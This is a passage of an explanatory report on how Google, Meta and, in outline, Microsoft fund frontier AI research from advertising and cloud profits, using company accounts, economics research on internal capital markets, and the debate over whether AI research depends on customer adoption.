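# How Google, Meta and Microsoft fund AI research from advertising and cloud profits

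## What does it mean for other businesses to pay for AI research, and why does it matter?

Google, Meta and Microsoft each earned large profits before they sold any generative AI. Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, makes most of its money from advertising, especially beside search results. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft sells office software and rents out computing power over the internet (cloud computing). These three incumbents now spend heavily on AI, including research towards frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and their older businesses supply much of the money. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent labs, have no older businesses to draw on, so they depend on selling AI and on outside investors, including some of the incumbents.

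A company cross-subsidizes an activity when that activity earns less than it costs and the company makes up the difference with profits from another. If sales of Google's AI products covered the cost of its AI research, there would be no cross-subsidy, even if Google kept the money in the same bank account as its income from search.

The source of the money matters to a dispute about how fast AI will advance. If a lab must sell AI to fund its research, that research will slow when people and firms are slow to adopt AI, use it extensively and pay for it. A company that funds its research from advertising may not have to wait for those sales.

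### Does research have to wait for customers?

The best-known case for gradual change is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. Its central prediction is that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". In *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman sets out the four steps the essay describes for each advance: researchers invent a method, developers build products on it, people and firms adopt them, and then organizations, laws and habits adapt. Economists call this spread through the economy diffusion.

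Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI research to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and so will arrive gradually even if capabilities keep improving fast. Neither this thesis nor their distinction between deployment and diffusion depends on who pays for the research. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day.

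The essay also links research to uptake, which Newman explains by the need for feedback from use. Waymo's self-driving cars took some twenty years to develop because each version had to learn from trials on real roads, whereas the chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself. If most useful work is more like driving than chess, developers must wait for people to use one generation of AI before they can build the next. Narayanan defended this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra worries about companies that "make enough money to keep going" and otherwise use their AI for AI research, so that the outside world sees little effect until very capable systems arrive all at once. Narayanan thinks this unlikely, since much of the learning has to happen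 through deployment, but allows that strong transfer from games and simulations to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the speed limit.

A separate argument is that AI research depends on customers taking up AI. Research needs computing power and staff, and the money for them has to come from sales or from investors who expect sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if labs devoted all their computing power to training new models and ignored customers, they would lack the revenue they need to raise money and buy the next year's computing power.

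Amodei's figures, which he offered as a toy model, also show that weak demand may not hurt research until later. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half to train models and half to run finished models for customers. The customers pay $150 billion, so the lab makes $50 billion. If fewer customers come than the lab expected, it uses the idle machines for research and trains stronger models at a loss. If more come, serving them leaves less computing power for research. Weak demand can therefore give research more computing power in a given year, but it leaves the lab with less money to pay for the next round.

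That penalty can be severe, because labs must commit to data centers a year or two ahead. Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. A lab that expected that growth to continue and bought $1 trillion a year of computing power for the end of 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue reached only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore buys less computing power than it might use.

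OpenAI's chief financial officer makes a similar case in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), arguing from the company's own growth that adoption brings in revenue, which pays for the next round of computing power and research. OpenAI's computing power grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Business Chief's *Open AI CFO* quotes Friar as calling such growth "earned, not subsidised". These figures don't establish whether revenue drove computing power or the other way around, and Friar also argues that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. They also don't show that revenue covered the costs. Amodei conceded to Patel that the leading labs were losing money, because a model might earn back twice its cost, but by then the lab is spending ten times as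 much to train the next one. Investors cover the shortfall, so even at an independent lab, the research that adoption makes possible depends partly on what investors expect customers to do later.

The objection is that an incumbent can skip the middle of this chain. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close to saying this in a July 2025 post that Reece (2025) reproduces. He promised hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power for "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, and added, "We have the capital from our business to do this." *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’* (Smith, 2025) reports that two months later he said wasting such a sum would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the greater risk.

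Zuckerberg was describing Meta's plans, not answering Narayanan and Kapoor, so the full objection has to be reconstructed from remarks like these. It would be that the money for research need not come from selling AI, because advertising, cloud computing and office software already produce it. A company with these businesses can therefore train the next model whether or not customers have adopted the last one, and it can survive a mistake about demand that would ruin a lab without them. Amodei's and Zuckerberg's remarks reflect this difference, although they were talking about sums of different sizes. Amodei treats a forecast that is wrong by one year as fatal, while Zuckerberg treats a very large loss as bearable.

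Even if the objection is right, it removes only the financial link. Hospitals and law firms would still change slowly, and developers might still need feedback from real use. But the rest of the world would get less warning, since capability could build up inside a few companies with little sign of it in sales. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside bottlenecks would remain. In a footnote to their guide, however, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and well-funded research with few customers is one way that might happen.

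### How to read the accounts

Judging whether older businesses are paying for AI requires looking at cash as well as profit, because the two can move in opposite directions. Northgate, an invented company, sells advertising and has begun to build AI. In the table below, amounts are in billions of dollars, servers last five years, and tax, interest and older equipment are left out for simplicity.

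| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 110 |
| Running costs | 50 | 55 |
| **Operating cash flow** | 50 | 55 |
| Capital expenditure | 40 | 60 |
| **Free cash flow** | 10 | −5 |
| Depreciation | 8 | 20 |
| **Profit** | 42 | 35 |

Operating cash flow is the cash Northgate's business brings in after running costs such as wages and electricity. Capital expenditure is what it spends on long-lived assets, in this case servers. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, though real companies define it slightly differently. In the second year, Northgate spends $5 billion more than it brings in, so it has to use savings or borrow.

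Yet Northgate reports a profit of $35 billion. Accountants spread the price of a server over its useful life instead of charging it all against profit in the year of purchase. The yearly charge, called depreciation, is $8 billion in the first year (one fifth of $40 billion) and $20 billion in the second (one fifth of $40 billion plus one fifth of $60 billion). Profit therefore falls and recovers later than cash does. If Northgate bought nothing in the third year, its free cash flow would jump at once, but the $20 billion charge would remain.

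Capital expenditure, the figure that companies and newspapers most often quote for "AI spending", is a poor measure of research. People tend to lump together three costs: researchers' pay, computing power for experiments and training, and computing power that serves customers. Only the first two are research. Suppose that in its second year Northgate pays its researchers $10 billion, which counts as a running cost and not as capital expenditure. Of the $60 billion it spends on servers, $20 billion goes on machines for research and training, and $40 billion on machines that answer customers' requests. Northgate has then spent $30 billion on research, half the headline figure of $60 billion.

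The cross-subsidy is smaller still. If AI customers pay Northgate $12 billion more than it costs to serve them, including wear on the servers, advertising has to cover the other $18 billion of the research bill. The $40 billion for customers' servers is closer to an advance, which customers repay over the following years if they come, but it becomes a subsidy too if they don't.

Research spending is harder to separate out in real accounts because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next, as they do in Amodei's example. The share that counts as research therefore changes with demand. Amodei's even split between training and customers was a simplification, and he said it was not exactly Anthropic's target.

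### How headquarters moves money

Economists have studied such transfers for decades, mostly in conglomerates, as "internal capital markets." In an ordinary capital market, a business that wants to invest asks a bank or shareholders for money. Inside a company with several businesses, each division asks headquarters, which can move cash from one division to another.

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argues that a company's headquarters can take the earnings of one division and give them to a more promising one, because it controls both. A bank can refuse a loan, but it cannot move earnings between its borrowers in this way. Stein calls this "winner-picking" and shows that it can make a company more valuable even if the company as a whole can raise no extra money. On this view, Alphabet is right to move cash from search to AI if AI is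 the better investment.

Brusco and Panunzi (2005) point out that Stein's favorable view of conglomerates fits poorly with the evidence that investors tend to value them at less than comparable separate businesses. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, a later paper by Scharfstein and Stein, offers one explanation. In its model, division managers lobby for resources and headquarters buys them off with bigger investment budgets, which leads to a kind of "socialism" in which strong divisions support weak ones. Whether headquarters is investing well or giving in to lobbying, outsiders see cash move from a profitable division to one that earns less, and only later results show which it was.

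A lab that depends on a sister division can also lose funding when that division has a bad year. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 fall in oil prices as a natural experiment. Cheaper oil hurt the oil companies' main business but gave them no obvious reason to invest less in their subsidiaries in other industries. The companies still cut investment in those subsidiaries, relative to what was typical in their industries, and the cuts fell mostly on units that the rest of the company had subsidized the year before. Applied to AI, the finding suggests that an incumbent's lab depends on another business's customers, and that a slump in advertising could shrink its budget however well the research was going.

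Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve, disputed the result. *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) finds that few of Lamont's companies behaved as if they were short of cash, and that most had plenty. If Schnure is right, the oil companies are weak evidence that a parent's bad year leaves its other units short of money. Both sides accept that it matters whether the parent is short of cash. For years the incumbents looked like Schnure's cash-rich companies, but the resemblance has weakened since 2026, when spending at Alphabet and Meta outgrew the cash from their operations.

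Bell Labs is the closest precedent for a research lab funded by other businesses. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly, and from 1925 it paid for the lab from the earnings of its telephone companies and its equipment maker, Western Electric. Researchers there built the first transistor in 1947, but AT&T did not bring its first large electronic telephone exchange into regular service until 1965. Other firms had by then been selling transistor radios for a decade. The research was therefore far ahead of its use in the business that paid for it. But AT&T had captive customers and regulators who let it recover its costs from them, and Google, Meta and Microsoft have neither in AI. Bell Labs' position also depended on the government, which made AT&T license its patents to others under an antitrust settlement in 1956 and broke up the telephone monopoly under another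 in 1984.

### What the objection needs

For the incumbents to keep research going regardless of uptake, three things have to be true.

A company that funds AI research from its other businesses needs those businesses to earn enough, and the amount required keeps growing. Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing power in 2026, that this was rising about threefold a year, and that each gigawatt cost $10–15 billion a year. At that rate, the industry would be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. These were rough mental estimates, and they cover customers' use as well as research. Even so, no advertising or software business of this size triples every year, so profits that could easily pay for one generation of models may not be enough two generations later.

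The money also helps only if it produces more capable AI. Amodei expects diminishing returns. In his example, raising the share of computing power used for training from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion and produces only a slightly larger model. Talented researchers may prefer to work elsewhere. And if Narayanan is right that much of the learning comes from real use, profits from other businesses can't make up for customers who are slow to adopt AI.

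Finally, funding research from the profits of other businesses can leave no outsider in a position to stop the spending. Reece says Zuckerberg could move so fast because "he runs the whole show", and founders' voting control does limit what other shareholders can do at Meta and Alphabet. Lenders can still refuse to lend or ask for a higher rate, but a company that pays for research out of its own cash doesn't need them. Once the cash runs short, it will need to borrow, and lenders will want to know when customers are going to pay.

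## How does Google pay for its AI research?

Google pays for its AI research mainly with money from advertising. Advertisers paid it $294.7 billion in 2025, or 73% of Alphabet's $402.8 billion in revenue. Alphabet's annual report lists advertising as the largest source of cash from operations.

Alphabet divides Google into two segments and reports revenue and profit for each. Google Services includes Search, YouTube, Android, Maps and the advertising on them, as well as consumer subscriptions and phones. Google Cloud rents out computing power and sells software to businesses, including access to Gemini, Google's family of frontier models.

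In 2025 Google Services had an operating profit of $139.4 billion on revenue of $342.7 billion. (Operating profit is what remains after running costs and depreciation, before interest, tax and gains on investments.) Google Cloud's operating profit was a tenth of that, $13.9 billion on revenue of $58.7 billion. Losses elsewhere in the company reduced Alphabet's total operating profit to $129.0 billion, less than Google Services earned alone. The largest loss was in the part of the accounts that covers Google's central AI research. Other Bets, a group of newer businesses that includes the self-driving car company Waymo, also lost money.

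### From an advertisement to a training run

On average, Google pays about 20 cents of each advertising dollar to partners, such as phone makers and browser companies that send it searches, and websites that carry its advertisements. It also pays its staff and the owners of YouTube videos, and covers the cost of the data centers that answer searches. Google Services as a whole spent 59 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025 and kept 41 cents as profit. Advertising alone is probably more profitable than that, since Alphabet says advertising margins are generally higher than those on subscriptions and devices.

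Alphabet can spend a segment's profit outside the segment that earned it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, considers each segment's profit when he allocates resources in the annual plan. Alphabet also runs its data centers centrally and, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, divides their cost among the segments "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue".

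Alphabet charges the cost of a server that ranks search results to Google Services. If Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, uses the same server to train a general Gemini model, Alphabet reports the cost on a separate line called "Alphabet-level activities", along with the pay of the people who develop the model. In 2025 the whole line equaled about 5% of Google Services revenue.

The cost of the machines enters this line gradually, because Alphabet generally depreciates servers over six years. Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and recorded $13.6 billion of depreciation, according to its second-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026). Most of the cost of its newest machines, whether they serve customers or researchers, has not yet reduced its profit.

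### What the research line contains

The table shows the loss on Alphabet-level activities beside the profits of the two Google segments, in billions of dollars.

| | Google Services profit | Google Cloud profit | Alphabet-level loss | Loss as a share of Google Services profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 95.9 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 121.3 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 8.7% |
| 2025 | 139.4 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 12.0% |
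| First quarter of 2026 | 40.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 13.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 39.5 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 14.6% |

Alphabet says the line "primarily" reflects its shared AI research and development. Read literally, that means more than half, or at least $8.4 billion in 2025. The rest consists of philanthropy, shared finance, personnel and legal costs, certain fines and settlements, severance pay, the cost of giving up offices, and small gains or losses on currency hedges.

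Some of these items are large enough to distort the trend. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, a glossary for investors, says the line includes most of the charges for the job cuts and office closures of 2023 and 2024. In 2023 those charges came to about $3.9 billion, and the line's total loss was $9.2 billion. The loss grew by only 15% the following year, but the research spending within it probably grew faster, because the 2023 figure included so much of these charges.

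Fines are harder to allow for, because Alphabet decides case by case where to record them, depending on the size of the fine and the business concerned. In 2025 it set aside $3.5 billion for a European Commission fine. It lists legal expenses among the costs that held back Google Services' profit that year, so at least some legal costs stayed out of the central line that includes research. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports a further $1.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for two fines under the European Union's Digital Markets Act. If Alphabet put that charge in the central line, that line's loss would rise by about a sixth of its second-quarter level without any extra research.

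The line also excludes some AI research. It covers "certain" shared work, mainly on general models, while Alphabet charges some engineering directly to the segments. The cost of adapting Gemini for Search or for a cloud customer may therefore appear under Google Services or Google Cloud, and Waymo's driving research is counted under Other Bets.

By contrast, Alphabet's total research and development spending, $61.1 billion in 2025, must be well above the cost of Google's frontier research. It also covers engineering on everything from Android to Maps, and most of a $2.1 billion pay charge at Waymo that resulted from an estimate of the value of Waymo's stock. The Alphabet-level loss is a better guide, though it is not exact.

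A more basic problem is that the central line has almost no income. It includes the cost of developing the general models, which Alphabet doesn't charge to Google Services or Google Cloud, though both use them. Google Cloud can therefore sell access to Gemini and report a profit that excludes much of what Gemini cost to create. The central line's loss measures how much money the rest of the company has to supply, but it doesn't measure whether Gemini earns back what Google spends on it.

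### How heavy the burden is

On these figures, Google Services' profit can easily cover the research. In the first half of 2026, the Alphabet-level loss was $11.2 billion, or 14% of that profit. If the profit had been half as large, the loss would have been 28% of it, which would have been uncomfortable but still affordable.

However, the loss in the first half of 2026 was 75% larger than a year earlier, while Google Services' profit rose by 22%. Most of the increase in the loss had happened by the second half of 2025, when it was already $10.4 billion.

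Google Cloud now also makes enough profit to support a research budget of this size, though advertising still brings in far more. In 2023, Cloud's profit would have covered less than a fifth of the Alphabet-level loss. In the first half of 2026, it made a profit of $15.4 billion, more than the whole loss, although some of that came from selling models funded at the Alphabet level.

That shift continued in the third quarter. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's revenue as $30.7 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and its operating profit as $11.1 billion. Advertising revenue grew 11% to $82.0 billion, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Advertising made up 64% of Alphabet's revenue, down from 73% in 2025.

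Everything outside Google Cloud earned $29.5 billion in the quarter, down from $32.0 billion in the second quarter. That total is the profit of Google Services minus the losses of Other Bets and the central line, so the fall could reflect weaker advertising profits, fines, heavier research spending or a mixture of these.

Building data centers takes much more cash than Alphabet's research expense suggests. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet had already sold shares and borrowed earlier in the year. But much of the building is for customers, so the negative cash flow doesn't show that Google can no longer afford its researchers.

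### How DeepMind became a central expense

Before Google treated frontier research as a cost of the whole company, it had two large AI labs and paid for them separately.

Google Brain began in 2011 as a project inside Google. Its researchers worked close to Google's products, and until 2023 Alphabet counted their cost as part of Google Services. DeepMind, a London startup founded in 2010, had no significant product to sell when Google bought it in January 2014. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

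DeepMind remained a British company and published its own accounts, which show one lab's finances unusually clearly. It lost £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. Its 2019 revenue of £266 million came from other Alphabet companies, which paid it for research. Alphabet also lent DeepMind the money to cover its losses.

Much of that lending was never repaid. According to the 2019 accounts, another Alphabet subsidiary, Google Ireland Holdings, had waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest that DeepMind owed. The waiver cost Alphabet no new cash, because DeepMind had already spent the money, and a loan between two subsidiaries cancels out in the parent's accounts. It still meant that Alphabet had paid for the research. An outside lender that lost £1.1 billion on a company with no independent customers would be unlikely to lend to it again, but Alphabet kept funding DeepMind, which it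 could do by moving money between its own businesses.

In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, after its revenue had tripled to £826 million. Its customers were still other Alphabet companies, so the revenue shows little about what the research would sell for on the open market, and Alphabet could have turned the profit back into a loss by paying less. Some of the work was valuable to Google, such as software that reduced the energy used to cool its data centers, but the accounts don't show whether the work as a whole was worth £826 million.

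Funding DeepMind also gave Google control over it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure that would have limited Google's power over their most advanced AI, and that Google had ended the talks without an agreement. By then DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it still had no comparable source of money outside Alphabet.

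The current arrangement dates from 2023. Before that, Alphabet reported DeepMind under Other Bets, alongside Waymo and other ventures that might one day stand alone. At the start of 2023, it moved DeepMind into its central costs, saying the lab was working increasingly with the rest of the company. That April, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. It also moved Google Brain's costs from Google Services to its central costs.

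The merger put the people and computing power for Gemini under one management. It also moved a cost out of Google Services, which made that segment look slightly more profitable, although Alphabet as a whole was spending no less. Outsiders now get less detail. DeepMind still publishes British accounts, but they cover only one legal entity, while the work on Gemini extends across several countries and former departments.

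### What Google's own chips change

Google can fund more research with its advertising profits than it could if it had to buy all its chips from other companies. Most AI companies train their models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google trains Gemini on tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs for the arithmetic that neural networks require.

Google first developed TPUs for its older businesses. Norman Jouppi and other Google engineers wrote in 2017 that the company had worried about the cost of speech recognition. In 2013 Google calculated that it might have to double its data centers if people spoke to its voice search for three minutes a day. It was using its first TPUs by 2015. Search and Google's other services used the chips enough to justify the cost of designing them, years before the company had a chatbot to sell.

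Google saves money by using its own chips, called TPUs, largely because it avoids paying Nvidia's profit. In recent years Nvidia has kept roughly three quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products. At that margin, a GPU that costs $10,000 to make sells for $40,000. Google still pays Broadcom to help develop TPUs and TSMC to manufacture them, and it employs its own designers. Suppose these expenses bring the cost of an equally powerful TPU to $20,000, half the price of the GPU. If GPUs would make up half the cost of a data center, and everything else costs the same, using TPUs saves Google a quarter of the total.

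These prices are invented, and the real saving depends on how well each chip runs a given model. Google also still relies on Nvidia. Alphabet describes its infrastructure as a mixture of TPUs and GPUs, and many cloud customers prefer GPUs because their software already runs on them. Still, a lab that pays a quarter less for computing power can train a larger model or run more experiments on the same budget, and it saves again with each new generation of machines.

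Using a TPU for research also costs Google more than it pays for the TPU, because it gives up revenue it could earn from customers. Google Cloud rents TPUs to customers, and in the second quarter of 2026 Google began to record revenue from selling complete TPU systems to a few customers for use in their own buildings. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from those agreements in 2027. Its inventory, mainly TPU hardware for sale and consumer devices, rose from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in six months.

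When Google DeepMind uses a TPU, Google can't rent or sell it to anyone else. Suppose a group of machines costs Google $1 billion a year to own and run, and a customer would pay $2 billion a year to use them. If researchers use the machines instead, Google records a research cost of $1 billion but gives up $2 billion of revenue. This matters only when customers are waiting, and at the end of June 2026 many were. Google Cloud's backlog, the revenue that customers had contracted for and Google had yet to earn, was $513.9 billion. As Google Cloud does better, Google gives up more revenue by keeping machines for research, though its reported research costs don't include that loss.

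Selling TPUs to outside customers also lowers the cost of the lab's own research. Designing a new generation of chips costs about the same whether Google makes a hundred thousand or a million, so the more it sells, the less of the design cost its research budget has to cover.

### The same profits at an outside lab

Google also pays for research that it doesn't run. It is a large shareholder in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. It first invested about $300 million around the end of 2022, and had put in more than $3 billion by early 2025. According to court documents that *The New York Times* obtained in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. Anthropic has since raised a great deal of money, and Google has invested again, so its share may have changed.

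In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies and similar investments, compared with $2.3 billion a year earlier. At the end of June it valued its main group of such stakes at $124.3 billion, most of it in a single company it did not name. It had also promised up to $20 billion to an unnamed private company by 2030, if that company met certain operational and financial milestones.

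The unnamed company is almost certainly Anthropic in both cases. 凤凰网 attributes Alphabet's second-quarter investment gains to holdings that include Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX shares were publicly traded by the end of June, and Alphabet listed its $94.1 billion holding in them separately. None of Alphabet's other known stakes in private companies is close to the size of the remaining stake.

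If so, Alphabet's recent payments to Anthropic may well exceed what it spent on its own general models in the same six months, when the entire Alphabet-level loss was $11.2 billion. Research is an expense, whereas the stake in Anthropic is an asset that Alphabet might sell for more than it paid. Under the definition of cross-subsidy used here, the investment is a subsidy only if it returns less than it cost, and so far the stake has gained enormously on paper.

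Those gains make Alphabet's net income a poor guide to what it can spend on research. In the second quarter of 2026 it reported net income of $112.2 billion, but that included $99.0 billion of pre-tax gains on shares, nearly all of them on shares it still held. In the third quarter, Xinhua reports, its shareholdings lost $8.7 billion, and net income fell by 24% from a year earlier even though operating profit rose by 30%. Neither the gains nor the loss had much to do with advertising or cloud computing. Alphabet can't use a rise in the value of its Anthropic shares to pay for a training run at Google until it sells some of them or borrows against them.

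Some of the cash returns to Google sooner, because Anthropic is also a customer. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Anthropic would use up to a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Advertising profit can thus go to Anthropic as an investment and come back as revenue for Google Cloud. Alphabet says that when it invests in a company and signs a commercial contract with it at about the same time, it has to judge whether to account for them as separate transactions. It adds that if the investment loses its value, Alphabet may have to reduce the revenue it expects from the contract.

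Google's money makes Anthropic's research less dependent on customers, though to a lesser degree than Alphabet's support did for DeepMind. Anthropic can spend the invested cash before its own sales could cover that spending. But if Anthropic is the company that was promised the $20 billion, it must meet operational and financial targets to receive the rest, and weak sales could prevent that. DeepMind received £1.1 billion in loans while it had almost no outside customers, and later did not have to repay them.

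## How does Meta pay for its AI research?

Meta depends on advertising even more than Google does. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, 98% of it from advertisers. Through 2025 it had no cloud business renting spare machines to outside customers, and it sold very little AI. Meta should therefore be the company most able to do frontier research without AI customers, if any company can.

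About 3.6 billion people use at least one of Meta's apps on a given day, mostly without paying. Meta sells advertisers space between users' posts. In 2025 it showed 12% more advertisements than the year before and charged 9% more for each. Its Family of Apps segment, which includes Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, made an operating profit of $102.5 billion, or 52% of its revenue. Meta's only other segment, Reality Labs, makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, and lost $19.2 billion.

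In the first nine months of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 29% to $181.7 billion, and 98% of it still came from advertising. But profit at its Family of Apps segment fell 6% from a year earlier, to $67.4 billion. (The third-quarter part of the profit figure comes from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.) Profit fell because of a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, the segment's profit would have grown by about 8%, still far more slowly than its revenue.

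### A lab inside the advertising segment

Meta doesn't report its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as a separate segment, so outsiders can't see what it costs. Alphabet at least reports a central line that consists mostly of shared AI research. At Meta, nearly all of the lab's cost must be inside the Family of Apps segment. The company said in January 2026 that infrastructure and technical staff, particularly for AI, would drive most of the year's growth in expenses, and that this growth would come from the Family of Apps. The segment's profit is therefore what remains after advertising has paid for the lab.

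Meta spent $57.4 billion on research and development in 2025, but this is only a loose upper limit on its AI research spending because it includes work on headsets and everyday engineering on the apps. Reality Labs' total costs were $21.4 billion, so at least $36.0 billion of the research and development spending belonged to the Family of Apps. An unknown part of that went to the AI lab.

The segment's margin is also shrinking. In its second-quarter results, Meta reported that the Family of Apps took in $27.2 billion more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its profit rose by only $3.6 billion. Costs therefore rose by $23.6 billion, of which legal charges and severance pay explain at most $3.6 billion. The other $20 billion or so covers AI research, but also the machines and people that run the apps.

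Meta budgeted more than $900 million for generative AI in 2024, according to court documents from a copyright suit by a group of authors that became public in 2025. That figure apparently excludes the computing power needed to train and run the models. Meta's spending has since grown so much that the figure is a poor guide to its current budget.

### From free models to a personal agent

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI research lab in 2013, and for years the lab published most of its work. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model for researchers. From July 2023 most companies could use its successors, the Llama models, for free.

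Some of the computing power for these models came from graphics processors that Meta bought in excess of what it needed to recommend short videos. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta had run short of processors when it tried to catch up with TikTok in recommending videos. In 2022 he ordered enough to solve that problem, then doubled the order in case another need arose. An AI startup would have had to persuade investors to pay for the extra processors, but Meta could buy them along with those its apps already needed.

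Zuckerberg explained in a July 2024 letter that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He argued that a company that depends on such sales would undercut itself by releasing its best model, whereas Meta would benefit if outside developers improved Llama and made it a standard. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's model, as it depends on Apple to reach people on iPhones. By March 2025 developers had downloaded Llama models a billion times. Meta was able to fund several generations of the models even though those downloads brought in almost no money.

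Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta delayed the largest version. Zuckerberg responded by spending much more. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta reported spending $15.1 billion on stakes in unnamed private companies that quarter. The Family of Apps took less than eight weeks to earn the price of the Scale stake, before tax.

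Wang became head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Zuckerberg announced at the end of June 2025. To staff it, Meta offered some researchers pay that few startups could match in cash. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted after Meta doubled the offer to about $250 million. That was less than the Family of Apps earned on an average day in 2025. Several researchers reportedly refused large offers, though.

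The lab released its first model in spring 2026, less than a year after Zuckerberg announced it, and Meta called the quarter a "milestone". In October it followed with Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg described in Meta's third-quarter results as "our first frontier model". (In 2024 he had used nearly the same words about Llama 3.1, calling it "frontier-level".)

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. In *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*, Riley (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks. That is fast for a new product, but the total is only 0.3% of the number of people who use Meta's apps each day. Zuckerberg's figure also includes everyone who set up an account, not just regular users.

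Meta has not launched Muse globally because it takes so much computing power. Zuckerberg expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, extra users of Muse take computing power away from research, as extra customers do in Amodei's example. But Muse users bring in money to replace that computing power only if they pay or lead to more advertising.

### What Meta earns from selling AI

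Meta doesn't report its revenue from AI, but its accounts suggest that it is small. The Family of Apps earned $2.6 billion outside advertising in 2025, or 1.3% of Meta's revenue. This "other revenue" includes the fees that businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp and subscriptions for verified accounts, neither of which is mainly a sale of AI. It also includes any share Meta receives of cloud companies' income from hosting Llama.

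The court documents from the authors' suit suggest that Meta had hoped for more. In 2024 it forecast that generative AI products would bring in $2–3 billion in 2025. AI would have had to supply more than three quarters of "other revenue" to reach even $2 billion within that category. But the documents don't define a generative AI product, so the forecast may have included some advertising or sales of smart glasses, which Meta reports under Reality Labs.

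Other revenue reached $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 73% more than a year earlier, and about $1.1 billion in the third quarter. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) mentions that Zuckerberg also plans to sell AI subscriptions. Even if all 10 million Muse account holders paid $20 a month, subscriptions would initially bring in $2.4 billion a year, little more than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

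These figures cover only direct sales of AI. AI also helps Meta choose which advertisements to show, and that income appears as advertising revenue. If only what customers pay for AI itself is counted, Meta's AI research depends almost entirely on other income.

### A decade of paying for Reality Labs

Meta has previously funded an expensive technology with few buyers. In 2014 it bought Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, for about $2 billion. In 2021 it changed its name from Facebook to Meta to signal a future in the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds. Zuckerberg justified the spending by saying that the metaverse could be worth trillions by 2030, according to TechSpot.

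The table shows what followed, in billions of dollars. Meta's separate figures for Reality Labs start in 2019.

| | Family of Apps profit | Reality Labs revenue | Reality Labs loss | Loss as a share of Family of Apps profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 16% |
| 2020 | 39.3 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 17% |
| 2021 | 56.9 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 18% |
| 2022 | 42.7 | 2.2 | 13.7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 62.9 | 1.9 | 16.1 | 26% |
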